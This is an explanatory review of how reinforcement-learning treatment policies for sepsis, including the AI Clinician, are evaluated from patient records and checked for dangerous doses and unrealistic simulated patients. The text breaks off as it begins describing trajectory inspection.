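# Sanity checks for treatment policies learned from patient records

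## What is a learned treatment policy, and why does it need sanity checks?

A learned treatment policy is a rule that a computer derives from the records of past patients. For each state a patient may be in, it gives a treatment or a probability for each possible treatment. Researchers usually derive these policies with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results may appear only much later. In games and robotics an algorithm can learn by trial and error, but a bad trial in a hospital may kill someone, so both the learning and the first evaluation rely on what doctors did in the past and what then happened to their patients. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, writes that sepsis is a recurring benchmark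 because its treatment is sequential, its outcomes are serious and large cohorts are available for study.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied a standard algorithm to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients in most danger, those with very high SOFA scores (a measure of how badly the organs are failing). Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records therefore linked aggressive treatment to poor outcomes and contained few or no severe cases with minimal treatment for comparison. As a result, the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which doctors rarely or never gave these patients, above aggressive treatment.

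The other policy decided only when to intubate a patient, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. This happened because the algorithm had identified patients who needed more care but could recommend only intubation. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could also choose intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), the overuse disappeared. In both cases, the policy followed from the data and options the researchers had supplied, not from a software malfunction.

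### One patient over twelve hours

An invented example shows what the terms mean. A woman of 68 with pneumonia arrives in intensive care with low blood pressure and a raised lactate, a sign that her tissues lack oxygen. Her vital signs, laboratory values and earlier treatment make up her *state*. Over the next four hours her doctor gives 500 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, and this combination is the *action*. At the second step her blood pressure has barely moved and she needs more oxygen (state B). The doctor cuts the fluid and starts a moderate dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. By the third step her blood pressure has recovered and her lactate is falling (state C), and the doctor begins to lower the dose. The pattern of such choices across all the doctors in the records is the *behaviour policy*.

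A *reward* is the number that the learning method is designed to maximise. In much sepsis work, it is zero until the end of treatment, when it might be +100 for survival and −100 for death. Survival and death are *absorbing states*, which end the modelled course. A discount factor, written γ, shrinks rewards that come later. A reward of 100 that arrives after 13 steps counts as about 88 now if γ is 0.99, but only about 51 if γ is 0.95. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward expected from following it.

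To predict where a treatment leads, researchers can build a *transition model*, which holds the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Suppose the records contain 40 occasions on which a patient in state B received the same doses as this woman. After 22 of them the patient moved to state C, after 14 to a state of deeper shock, D, and after 4 the patient died. The estimated probabilities are then 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. If C has a value of 70 and D a value of 20, the action is worth

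0.55 × 0.99 × 70 + 0.35 × 0.99 × 20 − 0.10 × 100 ≈ 35.

If fluid alone comes out at 28 by the same sum, the learned policy prefers the vasopressor in state B.

The same arithmetic also shows how a learned policy can leave the sickest patients untreated. If three patients in state B received nothing and all three moved to C, perhaps because they were less ill than the summary of their state suggests, "no treatment" would score 0.99 × 70, or about 69, and beat the treatment that is based on 40 cases. If every patient in the state was treated, the score for "no treatment" would depend on the method's default value or extrapolation. Even a default of zero would make "no treatment" score highest in a state so grave that every recorded treatment has a negative value.

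### Learning with and without a patient model

Model-based learning first estimates the transition model and then finds the actions with the highest value under it. With a limited number of states, counting is enough, as in the example. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) used a neural network as the patient model instead. One advantage of a transition model is that people can inspect it. It can generate whole patient courses, called roll-outs, and a clinician can judge whether real patients behave that way.

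Model-free learning skips this step and directly estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, a quantity known as the Q-value. It then recommends the action with the highest Q-value. A common version, fitted Q iteration, starts from rough Q-values and repeatedly corrects them against the recorded steps. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that most used model-free algorithms. These methods provide no simulated patient to inspect, but they still depend on the same records and the same definition of a state.

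### Three ways to estimate value from records

A new policy's value is the average result it would produce if doctors used it on many patients. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that average from the records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgement.

One approach is to simulate many patients with the transition model, letting the new policy choose each treatment and drawing each next state from the estimated probabilities, then average the final rewards. Every recorded patient contributes to the model, so the estimate is fairly stable, but any errors in the model carry over to it. Gottesman and colleagues offer a rough formula that can reveal such errors. If a fraction m of patients die and the average stay lasts T steps, the value is about γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m). In their cohort 21% died, stays averaged 13 steps and γ was 0.95, so the doctors' policy has a value of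 about 30. A policy under which nobody died would reach about 50. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at nearly 70, which would require stays of about half the usual length even if nobody died.

Importance sampling reweights the real patients instead of simulating new ones, so that those whose treatment resembles the new policy count for more. A patient's weight is a product over all her steps. Each factor is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose the new policy would have made all three of the choices in the example, and that doctors make them in those states 50%, 25% and 20% of the time. The woman's weight is then 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, so her survival counts forty times. If the policy would have made a different choice from her doctor at even one step, her weight would be zero. With enough data, the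 method gives the right answer on average, provided that the state captures the reasons for treatment. When stays are long and few patients match the policy, the estimate varies widely. Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, which makes the results steadier but adds some bias.

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which works like fitted Q iteration but keeps the policy fixed. For each recorded step, FQE adds the reward received to the discounted value of the next state, assuming the new policy takes over from there. It fits a function to these sums, uses that function to recalculate them, and repeats. The first pass captures only immediate rewards, and each further pass carries the final +100 or −100 one step back towards admission. FQE uses far more of the data than importance sampling does. It is less reliable when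 the new policy picks a dose in the next state that doctors rarely gave, because the fitted function must then extrapolate.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the three methods using a sepsis simulator in which the true value of every policy is known. They trained 96 candidate policies and checked how well each method ranked them. The rank correlation with the truth, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.89 for FQE, 0.74 for weighted importance sampling and 0.66 for simulation from a learned model. Simulation underestimated policy values here but overestimated them in the hospital data, so its bias can go either way. The test was also easier than one on real records, because the simulated doctors, unlike real ones, chose treatments at random, which gave every treatment a fair number of cases.

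A shortcut is to estimate a policy's value directly from the Q-values used to learn it. In the simulator, these estimates ranked policies poorly, with a correlation below 0.3. On real records, they can also be far too high. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found that in a stroke registry, direct Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE estimates across about 450 runs.

### The AI Clinician

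The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States, from the larger eICU Research Institute database (eRI).

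They described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They clustered these descriptions into 750 states and added two absorbing states, for discharge and death. Fluid and vasopressor each had five dose levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors had given, which makes 25 combinations. The top vasopressor level covered doses above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The eRI data lacked 90-day outcomes, so there they used death in hospital.

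Komorowski and colleagues used model-based learning. They counted transitions in 80% of the MIMIC-III patients, excluded transitions seen fewer than five times as a safety measure, and solved the resulting model for the policy with the highest value. (They used a model-free method related to Q-learning only to value the doctors' own decisions, though some later papers describe the system as Q-learning.) They repeated the procedure 500 times with different clusterings, estimated each policy's value on the remaining 20% of patients by weighted importance sampling, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. They evaluated a softened version, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the last 1% over the other doses, so that a single disagreement between policy and doctor would not reduce a patient's weight to zero.

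Researchers in the field commonly use four-hour steps, though with little justification. Sun and Tang (2026) found the best overall performance and stability with steps of one and two hours in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

On the eRI patients, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. They concluded that the value of the system's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians, but called for prospective trials. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival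 for sepsis patients*, mentioned plans to trial the system in UK hospitals and commercialise it. Whether the evaluation supports the claims has been in dispute since 2019.

### Why a high value is not enough

Converting values to death rates gives a first reason for caution. In the eRI cohort, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. With γ at 0.99, that death rate gives the doctors' value of 56.9 if courses lasted about 17 steps, just under the 72-hour limit. If every patient survived, courses of that length would score about 84. Taken at face value, the AI Clinician's 84.5 therefore means that different doses of two familiar treatments would have prevented practically every death. Yet Komorowski and colleagues observe that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments for the disease had failed to lower mortality. The conversion is rough, because importance sampling weights patients unequally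 and shorter stays also raise the score. Still, a result this large is better treated as a reason to look for errors than as a forecast.

Confounding, which arises when something such as severity of illness affects both the treatment and the outcome, can distort a learned policy. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained policies on 21,189 intensive-care stays and found a bias against aggressive treatment. When a state mixes patients in septic shock with others who are less ill, the patients in shock receive more drugs and die more often, which makes the drugs look harmful. The researchers reduced the problem by redrawing the states so that patients within each one were more alike. Even so, the estimated value of giving no vasopressors and hardly any fluid did not differ significantly from that of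 the doctors' actual practice. Few clinicians would believe this about sepsis, and an error in the estimate is a more plausible explanation. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that "zero-drug" policies have also scored well in other sepsis studies, by the same methods used to justify learned policies.

A better estimator does not fix this, because all three methods assume that the recorded state fully explains why patients received the treatments they did. They also take the researchers' list of actions as given, so a policy that can only intubate may earn a high value simply because it is compared with others limited to the same action. Nor do they correct errors made in preparing the data. Frost and colleagues trained policies for insulin dosing on data from virtual patients with diabetes, some of it averaged into blocks of two or four hours. FQE on the averaged data predicted returns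 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved when tested on the virtual patients. All the policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data. In a hospital, researchers would not have had the policies' actual returns to compare with the predictions.

Learned treatment policies are usually evaluated only on retrospective data. Of the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues, published between 2016 and 2026, 45 relied only on retrospective evaluation and three included a prospective trial in humans. Newer kinds of model have the same limitation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) presents a language-model policy that assigns a probability to each treatment in a fixed set so that off-policy evaluation can apply to it, but the records still contain outcomes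 only for treatments that patients received.

Less than three months after the AI Clinician paper, *Nature Medicine* published a short comment, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). Three of its seven authors, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had also built the AI Clinician. The comment lists three questions for readers of such studies.

The guidelines' first question is whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. Neither a clinician nor an algorithm can choose a vasopressor dose sensibly without knowing about a patient's heart disease or the past day's events. No statistical test can establish that the list of variables is complete, so people who know the disease have to judge whether it is. The next question is "How big was that big data, really?" The more decisions a stay contains, the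 fewer patients received every treatment the new policy would have given. For one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients yielded an effective sample of a few dozen. The guidelines conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining current practice, and less so for discovering new treatments.

The last question is whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. A policy rewarded only for good blood pressure may overdose patients on vasopressors and do lasting harm. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment change. Gottesman and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine the policy itself as well as its score. The guidelines include little on how to do this or on what result should count as a failure.

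Later work has developed many of these checks. The simplest is to look at the recommended doses and whether they vary sensibly with the severity of illness. For model-based policies, clinicians can compare simulated patient courses with real ones, a method known as trajectory inspection. Other checks examine the evidence for a policy's estimated value: how often doctors gave the recommended treatments, how many patients the estimate effectively depends on, and whether lower mortality among patients whose doctors agreed with the policy is evidence that the policy works. Researchers can also check whether the reward reflects what treatment did for the patient, whether repeating the analysis gives the same advice, and how clinicians respond to that advice.

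## Does the policy avoid dangerous doses and respond to illness in the right direction?

Researchers can judge a policy's recommended doses directly, without estimating the policy's value. They can list in advance which decisions would endanger which patients, then count how often the policy makes those decisions. They can also change one measurement in a patient's record, such as the lactate, and check whether the recommended dose rises or falls as a doctor would expect.

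### Counting hazardous decisions

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) counted the AI Clinician's hazardous decisions. Three of the six authors, Komorowski, Gordon and Faisal, had also built the system. The team followed a safety engineering method in which developers list a system's hazards, turn them into requirements and adjust the model to meet them. Doctors have no agreed list of forbidden doses in sepsis, so the team used expert opinion and the literature to define four scenarios, covering too little fluid, too much fluid, too little vasopressor and too much vasopressor. The definitions use mean arterial pressure (MAP), which doctors have traditionally tried to keep above 65 mmHg in sepsis, and central venous pressure (CVP), a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

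| Scenario | Patient's condition (pressures in mmHg) | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | Hazardous decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (above 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or lower, CVP 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
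| D | MAP 75 or higher, CVP 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose (above 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The records, again from MIMIC-III, contained 984,269 decision points. Doctors made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of them, or 2.2%. (The total of the table's last column is 1,000 higher, presumably because one decision can fit two scenarios.) The AI Clinician would have made a hazardous decision at 20,079.

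Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a reward that also subtracted 30 points wherever a doctor in the records had made a hazardous decision. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the policy. The retrained policy made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors, and recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Its estimated value stayed far above the doctors', though that estimate depends on the reward.

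These differences are small. The original policy made 1,410 fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors, or about one fewer for every 700 decision points. That advantage would disappear if the doctors had good but unrecorded reasons for one in fifteen of their hazardous decisions and the policy had none for its own. Retraining removed only another 1,150 hazardous decisions, even though the researchers penalised the same kind of decision they later counted and used the training data for the count.

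The penalty had a limited effect partly because the model can still recommend a hazardous dose if it estimates that the dose will gain more than 30 points in other ways. If the retrained version kept the AI Clinician's 750 clustered states, the penalty would also have been weaker in any state that mixed patients from both sides of a threshold. A simple rule blocking the four decisions would have cut the count to zero without improving any other recommendation.

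The statistical tests also overstate the evidence. Festor and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, over a range of blood-pressure thresholds, with no significant difference in C. Their test assumes that the decision points are independent, but each patient probably contributes nearly 50 of them. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) applied the AI Clinician's selection rules to the same database and obtained 984,010 hourly steps from 20,587 admissions, and the decision points here are probably hourly too. One patient whose pressure stays low overnight could add eight or more hazardous decisions to scenario A, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the doctors' total.

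Any such count depends on where researchers set the limits. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets its safety limit for lactate at 8.5 mmol/L. It notes that this limit needs more clinical scrutiny, because levels above 2 are abnormal and levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit at 4.0 and also limits vasopressor dose and oxygen saturation. A policy that held a patient's lactate at 6 would satisfy the first lactate limit and break the second. Checking a lactate limit also requires the patient's lactate after treatment, which a patient model has to predict if the policy is untested, whereas Festor and colleagues needed only the recorded state and the recommended dose.

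### When a doctor's "unsafe" decision has a reason

To see which patients were involved, Festor and colleagues trained further models to predict when doctors would make a hazardous decision. In scenario A, these patients tended to be unsedated, with low SOFA scores and low lactate, so doctors may have tolerated a low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. In scenario B, doctors may want the pressure high. For example, they give vasopressors when arteries in the brain go into spasm after some brain haemorrhages. Other decisions look more like mistakes. The sickest patients in scenario B may have stayed on a high dose because nobody turned it down. In scenario D, doctors gave large volumes of fluid to patients who were passing little urine, which is a common response but can do harm.

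Dying patients create a harder problem. When a patient or family decides against further life support, doctors switch to comfort care, which *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* describes as treating only symptoms. They may stop the vasopressor while the patient's pressure is low and her lactate is high. The database then shows a very sick patient who received no treatment, which counts as a hazardous decision under scenario A. Such cases are common among patients who die. In *Dying in the Intensive Care Unit (ICU)*, a study of one German hospital, doctors had withheld or withdrawn therapy before most deaths.

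These records distort a policy differently depending on how it learns. A model trained to imitate doctors may learn that doctors stop vasopressors when patients are sickest. For a method that maximises survival, the deaths that follow these withdrawals carry a large negative reward, which makes stopping treatment look worse than it was and continuing it look better.

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found a gap of this second kind. Among patients who died, their policies consistently recommended vasopressors as death approached. Doctors had given these drugs only about 40% of the time, and that share fell rapidly in the last ten hours. The result stayed much the same after several changes to the algorithm. The researchers point out that their data did not include families' decisions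 to stop treatment, so the gap does not mean the doctors were treating patients badly.

Researchers can try to remove such patients beforehand. The AI Clinician's code drops patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the data window and who had received a vasopressor at some point but were off it when the window closed. *Trajectory Inspection* explains that these patients may have been on comfort care. The rule misses patients who never received a vasopressor and those who lived for another two days. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but still expected some end-of-life patients to remain. They warn that these patients would inflate the doctors' count of unsafe decisions and distort what the policy learns.

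A careless measure of agreement with doctors can even reward a policy for learning the wrong thing. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often a policy matches doctors' choices in the last few steps of a stay, and its preferred method scores 86%, against 75% for a rival. The paper treats agreement before a death as a sign that the policy recognised a crisis and did what a clinician would think best. But if the doctor stopped the vasopressor at the family's request, a policy gets credit for stopping it too, even if the patient could have lived.

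### Three audits that change the patient

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, designed three tests, called counterfactual clinical audits, to expose policies that have copied the withdrawal of treatment. Each test alters part of a patient's recorded history, feeds the altered history to the policy and compares the doses.

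Ren and Liao audited two models trained on MIMIC-III. Both models receive 44 patient variables over six four-hour steps and recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. The Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT) is a neural network for sequences, trained to reproduce the doctors' doses. It also receives the earlier doses and the total reward still to come. The Historical Causal Transformer (HCT-RL), which Ren and Liao designed, does not receive the earlier doses. It learns partly by imitation and partly from estimated values, using a method that lowers the estimates for doses the records do not contain.

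MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its imitation error, the mean squared difference from the doctors' doses, was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Its FQE value was slightly higher, at 65.3 compared with 63.4.

#### Noise in the creatinine

The first audit adds random noise to each patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and records how far the doses move:

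S = E ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

Here s is the recorded history, s′ is the same history with the noise added, and π gives the pair of doses. The bars give the straight-line distance between the two pairs, and E is the average over test patients. Ren and Liao reason that creatinine has no direct bearing on blood pressure or blood flow, so a sound policy should have an S close to zero.

Over five training runs with different random seeds, S averaged 0.060 for MedDT and 0.032 for HCT-RL. Ren and Liao report a wider gap in their text, 0.058 against 0.021, but those figures come from a single run. They repeated the audit without retraining on MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital. They write that MedDT's sensitivity rose to 0.10 there, but that figure also comes from one run. MedDT's five-run average was 0.062, almost the same as before, while HCT-RL's fell to 0.003.

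The clinical premise is weak, because creatinine does matter to these decisions. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how intensive-care doctors use AI advice in sepsis, notes that kidney injury can limit the use of both fluids and vasopressors. The audit would therefore penalize a policy for reasonably giving less fluid when the kidneys are failing, and would give its best score, zero, to a policy that gave every patient the same dose. The audit does provide some information about stability. Ren and Liao drew the noise separately for each four-hour step, so creatinine jumps up and down in a way that looks more like measurement error than kidney disease, and a policy should not change its doses much in response.

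#### Lactate from low to high

The second audit goes to the heart of their argument. Ren and Liao set the lactate to one value, ℓ, at all six steps in every test patient, leave everything else as recorded, and calculate the average amount of treatment:

A(ℓ) = E ‖π(s with lactate set to ℓ)‖

They repeat this for 15 evenly spaced values, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above it. Then they calculate the rank correlation between lactate and treatment, which is +1 if treatment rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. International guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so Ren and Liao expect a positive correlation.

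HCT-RL scored +1.00 and MedDT scored −0.67. MedDT's average treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the highest values. A policy that really withdrew support as patients got sicker would be dangerous, and neither the imitation error nor FQE had detected this pattern.

However, a rank correlation does not measure the size of a change. HCT-RL got a perfect score with a rise in treatment of only about 10% over a range of seven standard deviations, and a rise of 0.1% would have given the same score.

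The audit also combines the two drugs in one number. Suppose a policy cuts fluid from 1.0 to 0.6 and raises the vasopressor from 0.2 to 0.5, measured on a common scale. The combined amount falls from 1.02 to 0.78, which would look like a withdrawal of treatment although the vasopressor dose has more than doubled. Ren and Liao write in their abstract that MedDT reduces vasopressors as lactate rises, but the audit does not measure vasopressors separately. The guidelines they cite recommend adjusting vasopressors to reach blood-pressure targets, but blood pressure never changes in the audit.

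A more general problem is that the altered patients may not be possible. A(ℓ) has the same form as a partial dependence plot, a standard tool for inspecting prediction models that shows the average prediction as one input changes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that changing one input alone produces unrealistic cases when inputs depend on one another, and that an evenly spaced grid can also include unrealistic values of that input. The model then has to extrapolate, so its output may reveal little about how it treats real patients.

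Both warnings apply to lactate. A patient whose lactate has been five standard deviations above average for a day will usually have other abnormal results, such as acidic blood, but the altered record keeps the real patient's other results. The lowest lactate value tested, two standard deviations below the mean, may be impossible. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) reports a median lactate of 1.5 in another sepsis cohort from MIMIC-III, with half of patients between 1.1 and 2.2. A few very high values inflate the standard deviation, so the lowest value tested is probably close to zero or even negative. Ren and Liao calculate their percentage changes from this value.

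The mismatch is probably worse for MedDT because, unlike HCT-RL, it receives the earlier doses as input. If its other inputs also stay as recorded, its altered history combines a full day of very high lactate with the doses that doctors gave a patient whose lactate may have been normal. No doctor in the records faced that combination.

Researchers could make the test more realistic by restricting the sweep to values that occur in similar patients and changing related measurements along with the lactate. They could also look at each patient's curve before averaging. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that a partial dependence plot is the average of these individual curves, and that the curves can show whether the effect differs between patients. A policy might raise treatment for patients in shock and lower it for those already overloaded with fluid, and the average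 would hide both responses.

#### Low pressure with and without other signs of shock

The third audit goes some way towards this, because it changes several measurements together. In one version only the blood pressure falls, from one standard deviation above the mean to two below. In the other, heart rate and lactate rise as the pressure falls, as they would in worsening shock. Ren and Liao fit a straight line to the average vasopressor dose in each version and compare the slopes:

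Δ = |b₂| − |b₁|

The slope is b₁ when the pressure changes alone and b₂ when all three change. A positive Δ is meant to show that the policy raises the dose faster when all three worsen than when only the pressure does. On MIMIC-III, HCT-RL's Δ was positive and MedDT's was about zero. On MIMIC-IV, MedDT gave less vasopressor when the other signs of shock were present than when the pressure fell alone.

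The formula ignores the sign of each slope. A policy that raised the dose gently when only the pressure fell (b₁ = 0.1), but cut it steeply when the patient was also in shock (b₂ = −0.3), would score +0.2 and pass. Anyone using this audit needs to look at the dose curves as well as Δ.

MedDT's result on MIMIC-III also complicates the lactate finding. Adding a rising lactate and a faster heart rate barely changed the model's vasopressor slope. If the model had learned to stop vasopressors as lactate rises, the slope should have flattened, unless the faster heart rate cancelled the effect. Much of the fall in treatment in the lactate audit may therefore have been in fluid, which doctors have good reason to limit in patients who have already received several litres.

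### Did MedDT learn from comfort care?

Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's response to lactate to comfort care. They argue that very high lactate often coincides with a decision to stop treatment, and that a model given earlier doses reproduces the pattern. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curve and did not identify any comfort-care patients. Their data pipeline follows Komorowski and colleagues, so the three-condition rule may already have removed some of these patients. Extrapolation to impossible patients, or doctors' caution about fluid overload, could also produce a similar curve.

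They write that the records contain no labels separating comfort care from other treatment, but such information exists. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* removed every time step after a comfort-measures order from its MIMIC-IV data. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* obtained such orders from the order-entry system at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* prints MIMIC-III nursing notes that describe families' discussions about moving to comfort care. One patient was on the maximum vasopressor dose when the family asked for comfort care, and died shortly afterwards.

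Other databases also record decisions to limit treatment. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, 96% of 136,236 American admissions had a code status, the order that sets limits on treatment, documented within 24 hours. Only 0.6% were on comfort measures alone by then, and 74% of those patients died. If sepsis patients are similar, most of the withdrawals that could mislead a model happen after the first day.

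With such labels, researchers could delete the steps after each comfort-care order, retrain MedDT and repeat the lactate audit. If treatment no longer fell as lactate rose, comfort care would be the likely cause of the original decline. Otherwise, the decline would need another explanation.

The comparison with HCT-RL does not establish the cause, because the two models differ in several ways. HCT-RL leaves out earlier doses, learns from estimated values, and multiplies the imitation error by 21 wherever the doctor gave more than a trace of treatment. That multiplier alone could push it towards higher doses for sicker patients. HCT-RL also gives more weight to decisions that were unusual for the patient's state, which is meant to reduce the influence of routine withdrawals. But if most patients with a very high lactate receive full treatment, withdrawal is the unusual decision and gains weight.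 Ren and Liao blame the earlier doses but did not isolate their effect by testing MedDT without them.

The authors also report the lactate and shock audits for only one of the five training runs, the one with the lowest imitation error on validation data, and acknowledge that variation between runs needs more study. The lactate audit has no MIMIC-IV result. The study shows that a model can imitate doctors closely and still respond strangely to an altered patient. It is weak evidence that HCT-RL is the safer policy, because it covers one run of each model and the authors designed one of the two.

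### What passing both tests would mean

A policy that passes both tests avoids a short list of recognised errors, and its doses rise when certain measurements get worse. A hand-written rule could pass without learning anything from patients' outcomes if it always treated a MAP below 55, never gave the highest vasopressor dose when the pressure was high, and raised each dose slightly as lactate rose. Passing is therefore not evidence that a policy would save lives. Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of the decisions they labelled safe or unsafe. Ren and Liao regard their audits as a screen, after which a policy would still need a prospective clinical study.

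The list of errors is also incomplete. Festor and colleagues mention fluid for patients with heart failure as a hazard still to be added. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) give another example in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Electronic records miss some of the fluid a patient loses, so the AI Clinician might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A scenario defined from the recorded data would not catch this error.

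Both tests also examine one recommendation at a time. Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states and could therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose. According to *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark built from patient records, such changes can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. A policy could go from no vasopressor to a high dose and back within eight hours, even if each dose was acceptable for the patient's state at the time. Researchers can find such swings only by comparing consecutive recommendations for the same patient.

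## Do patients in the model behave like real patients?

A policy learned from a transition model also depends on how the model's patients respond to treatment. Errors that make a treatment look too good do the most harm, because the learning method favours treatments that lead to survival in the model. If the model wrongly gives patients in deep shock a 10% chance of going home within four hours of a certain dose, the method may recommend that dose because of it. Researchers can look for such errors by comparing simulated patient courses with real ones, especially how they end.

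### Average mortality and length of stay

The AI Clinician's developers compared simulated patients with real ones after Jeter and colleagues asked, in a published critique, how well the transition model fitted the data. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes 2.5 million simulated courses, run in 1,000 batches of 2,500. Each course began in a randomly drawn state and followed the doctors' policy until death or successful discharge. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data. The average course lasted 14.51 four-hour steps, compared with 14.42. The developers called these results "very accurate".

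A model can match both averages and still be badly wrong. Imagine one with a single state that holds every patient. At each step a course has a 1 in 14.42 chance of ending, and 22.5% of endings are deaths. Average length and mortality then match the data exactly, although the model contains no information about illness or treatment. The share of courses that end within three steps, or 12 hours, is

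1 − (1 − 1/14.42)³ ≈ 0.19,

ignoring the 20-step limit on the real courses. In the data, lengths had a standard deviation of 3.75 steps, so a three-step course was about three standard deviations below the average.

In fact, a model built by counting transitions can hardly fail this test on its own data. Let n(s) be the average number of visits per patient to state s, d(s) the share of patients who start there, and P(s′ | s) the probability of moving from s to s′ under the doctors' policy. Every visit to a state is either a start or an arrival from some state, so

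n(s′) = d(s′) + Σ n(s) P(s′ | s).

The recorded visits satisfy this equation because P(s′ | s) is the share of recorded visits to s that led to s′. The simulated visits satisfy it too. If every course eventually ends, the equation has only one solution, so the simulated and recorded n(s) must match. The average length is the sum of all the n(s), and the death rate is the sum of n(s) P(death | s), so both must also match the data, even if the model gets the timing of events wrong. The AI Clinician's small discrepancies may come from the rare transitions its developers removed or from the way they drew the starting states. Comparing the model with patients whose records weren't used to build it would be a harder test.

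The spread of the lengths is more revealing, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of it. Komorowski and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.75 steps for the real courses and 0.23 for the simulated ones, but the first is for individual patients and the second is for averages over batches of 2,500 independent courses. The standard deviation of a single course is 50 times that of a batch average, so for the simulated courses it was about 0.23 × 50 = 11.5 steps. That is three times the real figure and not far from the 14 steps of the single-state model. Real courses stopped at 20 steps while simulated ones could run longer, which explains some of the extra spread. But since the averages agree, any simulated courses that were too long must have been offset by others that were too short.

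### Setting simulated courses beside the medical notes

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Christina Ji, Michael Oberst, Sanjat Kanjilal and David Sontag devised a way for clinicians to examine individual simulated patients. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. They then selected suspicious cases, compared the simulated courses with the patients' records, and checked whether the problems they found appeared across the whole dataset.

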